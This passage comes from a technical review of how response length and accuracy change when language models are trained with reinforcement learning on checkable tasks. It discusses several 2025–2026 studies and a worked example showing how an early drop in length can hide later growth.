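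Most of the gain came from better reasoning rather than better formatting. The team sorted the wrong answers into reasoning errors and format errors, in which the reasoning was right but the model presented the answer incorrectly. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to 19.6%, which accounts for 7.0 of the 8.2 points gained. Format errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

Training may mostly have made the model more reliable at using methods it already knew. Training on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training set contained almost no programming. Another copy of the model was trained only on chat prompts, with a reward model that had no access to reference answers, and still reached 79.2% on MATH500. Training on just 1,000 prompts was also enough to produce most of the gain on checkable tasks. New mathematical knowledge would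 be unlikely to produce this pattern.

On 90 AIME problems, the trained model was also more likely than the base model to find at least one right answer in 32 attempts. This improvement does not require new methods either. If a model uses a successful method in 1% of its attempts, it has a 28% chance of using it at least once in 32 attempts. Doubling that rate to 2% raises the chance to 48%.

The run lacked most of the features that could lengthen responses by themselves. It used a token-mean loss, which has no length divisor, and $\lambda=1$, which keeps the reward from fading. The token limit of 3,072 was more than five times the length of a typical response on MATH500, and there was no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point. Selection would also leave length flat if longer and shorter answers to the same problem were right about equally often, but testing this would require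 the lengths of right and wrong answers during training.

This result shows that accuracy can rise without longer responses, but longer responses may still help on harder problems. The model's accuracy on AIME rose only from 7.7% to 14.3%, and the team plotted length for MATH500 and a chat benchmark, not for AIME. The plot also shows medians, which would barely move if a minority of responses became much longer. In the earlier comparison of models trained to write at different lengths, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose with length across nearly the whole range for two of the three models.

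### Agents and questions about images

*Learning What to Change* (2026) reports a much larger fall in length for a tool-using educational agent. Over 250 GRPO updates, the average response per turn shrank from 738 tokens to 308, while the success rate in training climbed. When the agent was given each test task three times, the number of tasks it completed all three times rose from 23 to 42, and the number it failed all three times fell from 21 to 6.

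An agent can write less per turn by taking more turns, so shorter turns don't show that it wrote less overall. Total output is stronger evidence, and it fell by 17% to 39% on seven of eight benchmarks outside the training tasks, without a loss of capability. Accuracy on a set of function-calling tests rose from 50.9% to 54.5%, and the agent completed 100 of 114 telecom support tasks, down from 102 before training.

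The starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, probably already wrote more than these tasks needed. If so, longer responses had no advantage in selection. The shorter style also carried over to tasks outside training, whereas Wan and colleagues found that training on hard problems lengthened the answers to easy ones.

*Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a training run for a model that answers questions about images. The average reward rose from 0.4–0.5 in the first twenty steps to 0.65–0.75 in the second half of training. Response length fluctuated but ended near its starting value, so the model is unlikely to have earned more reward merely by listing more candidate answers.

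Visual questions may need few written steps, since much of the difficulty can be in seeing the image correctly. In the earlier experiment, responses from the model trained with GSPO got shorter on visual problems. However, the self-distillation run also trained the model on token-level corrections from a teacher, which could have held length steady. A run with only the answer checker's reward would test this. The reward curve also comes from training problems, so it is weaker evidence of a gain than accuracy on a separate test.

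### Learning to stop

Responses can get shorter because the starting model writes too much. In *CodeReasoner*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a short Python program outputs for a given input, or to find an input that produces a given output. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The smaller model learned to question its own work as the larger one did, but often failed to stop. On one problem, it correctly noted that the input could be a string or a list, then went back and forth between the two without answering.

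The team then applied GRPO, with a reward of 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or any response over 4,096 tokens. The average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, so the success rate rose from about 30% to 90%. Responses got shorter, and the share that exceeded the limit fell from about 35% to 5%.

Learning to finish explains only part of this gain. At the start, 65% of responses finished, and about 46% of those were right. If the model had learned to finish 95% of the time without becoming more accurate, its success rate would have reached only 44%. The other 46 points of the gain must have come from better answers, though some of that may be memorization, because the model trained on the same problems twice.

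The fall in average length, by contrast, could come mostly from more responses finishing within the token limit. If those that finished averaged 600 tokens throughout training, the drop in truncation from 35% to 5% would by itself lower the overall average from about 1,820 tokens to 775. The published curve shows only the overall average.

The team also tested the two stages of training separately. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

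| Version | Finding an input, CRUXEval | Finding an input, LiveCodeBench | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 46.8% | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 45.6% | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.0% | 48.2% | 60.0% |
| Both | 86.3% | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| Final answer only, no working | 54.5% | 40.1% | 48.9% |

Fine-tuning alone made the model worse at finding inputs, the kind of task it got stuck on in the example. Adding reinforcement learning more than reversed the loss. The model scored low when it wrote no working, which suggests that it still needed to reason in writing, though not at such length.

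The token limit is the best explanation for the shorter responses. More than a third of responses initially scored 0 for exceeding it, which made the covariance between length and reward more negative. This run also divided GRPO's loss by response length, which favours long wrong answers, but the limit's effect was evidently stronger.

Later in training, much of the signal disappeared, because at a 90% success rate every response is correct in at least 59% of groups of five.

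*CodeReasoner* gives two reasons why its responses got shorter, while responses in mathematics runs often get longer. The first is that the fine-tuned model's responses were too long, which the truncation figures support. The second is the type of task, since another team had found that GRPO on code generation alone also shortened responses. A length curve for the version trained without fine-tuning would help separate these two reasons.

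### How an early drop can hide later growth

A model may drop unnecessary text early in training and develop longer reasoning later. A base model trained on a lot of code, for example, might add programs to its mathematical solutions even when they do not help. Selection alone can produce both the early shortening and the later lengthening.

Suppose a model answers a problem in three ways:

- 48% of its answers are plain solutions, with 300 tokens and a 50% success rate.
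- 50% include an unnecessary program, with 700 tokens and a 30% success rate.
- 2% include a useful check, with 600 tokens and a 75% success rate.

As in the earlier example, each round retrains the model on its right answers.

| Round | Answers with a program | Answers with a check | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 506 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 6% | 421 | 46.5% |
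| 4 | 10% | 16% | 387 | 51.9% |
| 6 | 3% | 31% | 406 | 57.2% |
| 8 | 1% | 51% | 457 | 62.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 70% | 512 | 67.6% |

Accuracy rises throughout, but length falls for the first four rounds and then recovers. At round 4, a researcher might conclude that shorter answers are better. Comparing only rounds 0 and 10 would suggest that length did not contribute to the gain, even though most answers by round 10 contain a check that doubles the length of a plain solution. Flat average length is therefore weak evidence that reasoning did not get longer.

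### A plateau in planning

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-32B to plan a long piece of writing before producing it, and they measured the length of the plan separately from the rest of the response. The reward included quality scores from learned models, as well as scores for format and suitable length, so this was not RLVR. The plans got longer during training, and then their length levelled off.

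The team argues that once the plan for a piece of writing is good enough, more planning adds little and takes up space the text needs. They say reasoning in mathematics, by contrast, can expand almost without limit. That contrast is too strong, because accuracy on mathematics problems can also fall when responses get very long.

The token limit may also have contributed to the plateau. The plan and the finished text shared a maximum of 14,000 tokens. At roughly four tokens for every three words, an 8,000-word text takes about 10,700 tokens, which leaves about 3,300 for the plan. Repeating the run with a higher limit would show whether planning had stopped being useful.

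Some of the gains did not depend on longer plans. The team repeated the training from a version of the model that had been pretrained on 30 billion more tokens, mostly books, reports and papers. The resulting model was rated 1,447 on a writing benchmark, compared with 1,221 without the extra pretraining, although its plans were only slightly longer. A version trained without planning was rated 668. Planning therefore seems to have helped a great deal, but the difference between the two planning models was probably due to the extra pretraining.

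### When responses shrink to almost nothing

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a fall in response length that they regard as a failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with GRPO on multiple-choice questions about recordings. Most of the reward was for choosing the right option, and a small part was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Over 400 steps, responses shrank to nearly zero tokens.

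Two more runs added a rubric reward, in which a second model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored the reasoning against a list of criteria. One of these runs also penalized length. The table gives accuracy on three audio benchmarks.

| Training | Response length | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Correctness and format | Fell to nearly zero | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
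| With rubric reward | Kept growing | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| With rubric reward and length penalty | Stable | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

The run whose responses collapsed in length still improved on all three benchmarks, but its responses no longer contained written reasoning that a person could check. In one example, the model's only justification was a sentence restating the wrong option. The rubric runs were more accurate, but Gemini's judgments gave them extra information about good reasoning, so we cannot attribute the difference to length.

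Most of these questions may not need many written steps. With the full method, accuracy on MMSU rose from 42.5% to 52.8% in the perception section but only from 79.8% to 80.5% in the reasoning section. If training mainly improved the model's audio perception, a short answer could be enough.

We would expect selection to produce the collapse if longer reasoning caused more mistakes. The team notes that extra reasoning can lead to invented details when a question only requires listening. The reward also did nothing to counteract the decline, because one sentence inside the tags scored as high as a careful explanation. Researchers could test whether the collapse did harm by comparing accuracy on multi-step questions before and after it.

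*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a milder fall in response length during test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on test problems without their reference answers. Average length dropped quickly to about 1,000 tokens, and its standard deviation shrank to 600–800. The team interprets this as the model collapsing onto a few patterns and learning shortcuts. A model that cuts filler could show the same changes, so accuracy on new problems is a better test of whether it learned shortcuts.

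To remedy this, the team added a bonus for right answers whose length differs from the average. Responses then grew to between 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, but this doesn't show that longer responses were more useful. If the bonus increases with distance from the average, it usually favours long responses, because a response can be much further above the average than below it. For example, if right answers have 500, 500, 500 and 2,500 tokens, the average is 1,000, and the longest answer is three times as far from it as the others.

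### Short baselines with an unclear cause

In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues at PayPal trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base on five different samples of 2,048 mathematics problems. Two of the five models trained with GRPO, a baseline, averaged only 652 and 831 tokens per response, although the limit was 10,240.

The team's own method changes how GRPO spreads each response's advantage over its tokens. Where the model's two most likely next tokens have similar probabilities, the token at that position receives more of the reward in a right answer and less of the penalty in a wrong one. For example, if the gaps between the two probabilities are 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20 at three positions in a right answer, the tokens there receive 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the response's advantage. In a wrong answer the order is reversed,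 and the average multiplier is 1 in both cases.

| Model | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, tokens | New method, accuracy | New method, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B-Base | 29.4% | 1,208 | 36.0% | 3,275 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.0% | 1,621 | 27.8% | 3,697 |

The figures are averages over all runs, with accuracy measured on six benchmarks. Across the ten MiniCPM runs, accuracy and response length had a correlation of 0.87. The new method also gained most, 9.5 and 7.6 points, on the two problem samples where GRPO's responses were shortest.

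These results fit two explanations. Better credit assignment may have improved the model's reasoning, with longer responses as a side effect, or the method may have helped mainly by preventing very short responses. The team suggests that close calls often begin new steps in a solution, so GRPO's uniform penalties may discourage those steps.

The method could also affect stopping directly. Under GRPO, the advantages of the stop tokens in a group sum to zero. If the model is usually confident when it stops, the new weighting gives stop tokens less of the reward in right answers and more of the penalty in wrong ones, so their total becomes negative. A negative total favours longer responses unless changes at other positions offset it.

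Increases in length do not closely match gains in accuracy across benchmarks. On HMMT 2026, a difficult competition, MiniCPM's responses became 3.7 times as long and accuracy rose by 3.0 points, which is within the margin of error. On the hardest level of MATH500, responses became 2.1 times as long and accuracy rose by 7.2 points. Separating the two explanations would require a GRPO baseline with responses of similar length and a run that gives extra credit to randomly chosen tokens, and the team acknowledges that it did neither.

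The short baselines also do not show accuracy rising without longer responses, because the team did not report the base models' scores. The runs may have improved a model that already wrote briefly, or made it worse.

The five baseline GRPO runs on MiniCPM used the same settings but different samples of 2,048 problems, and the trained models' average response lengths ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. One run with flat length shows that accuracy can rise without longer responses, but it takes several runs on different samples of problems to find out how often this happens with a given recipe.
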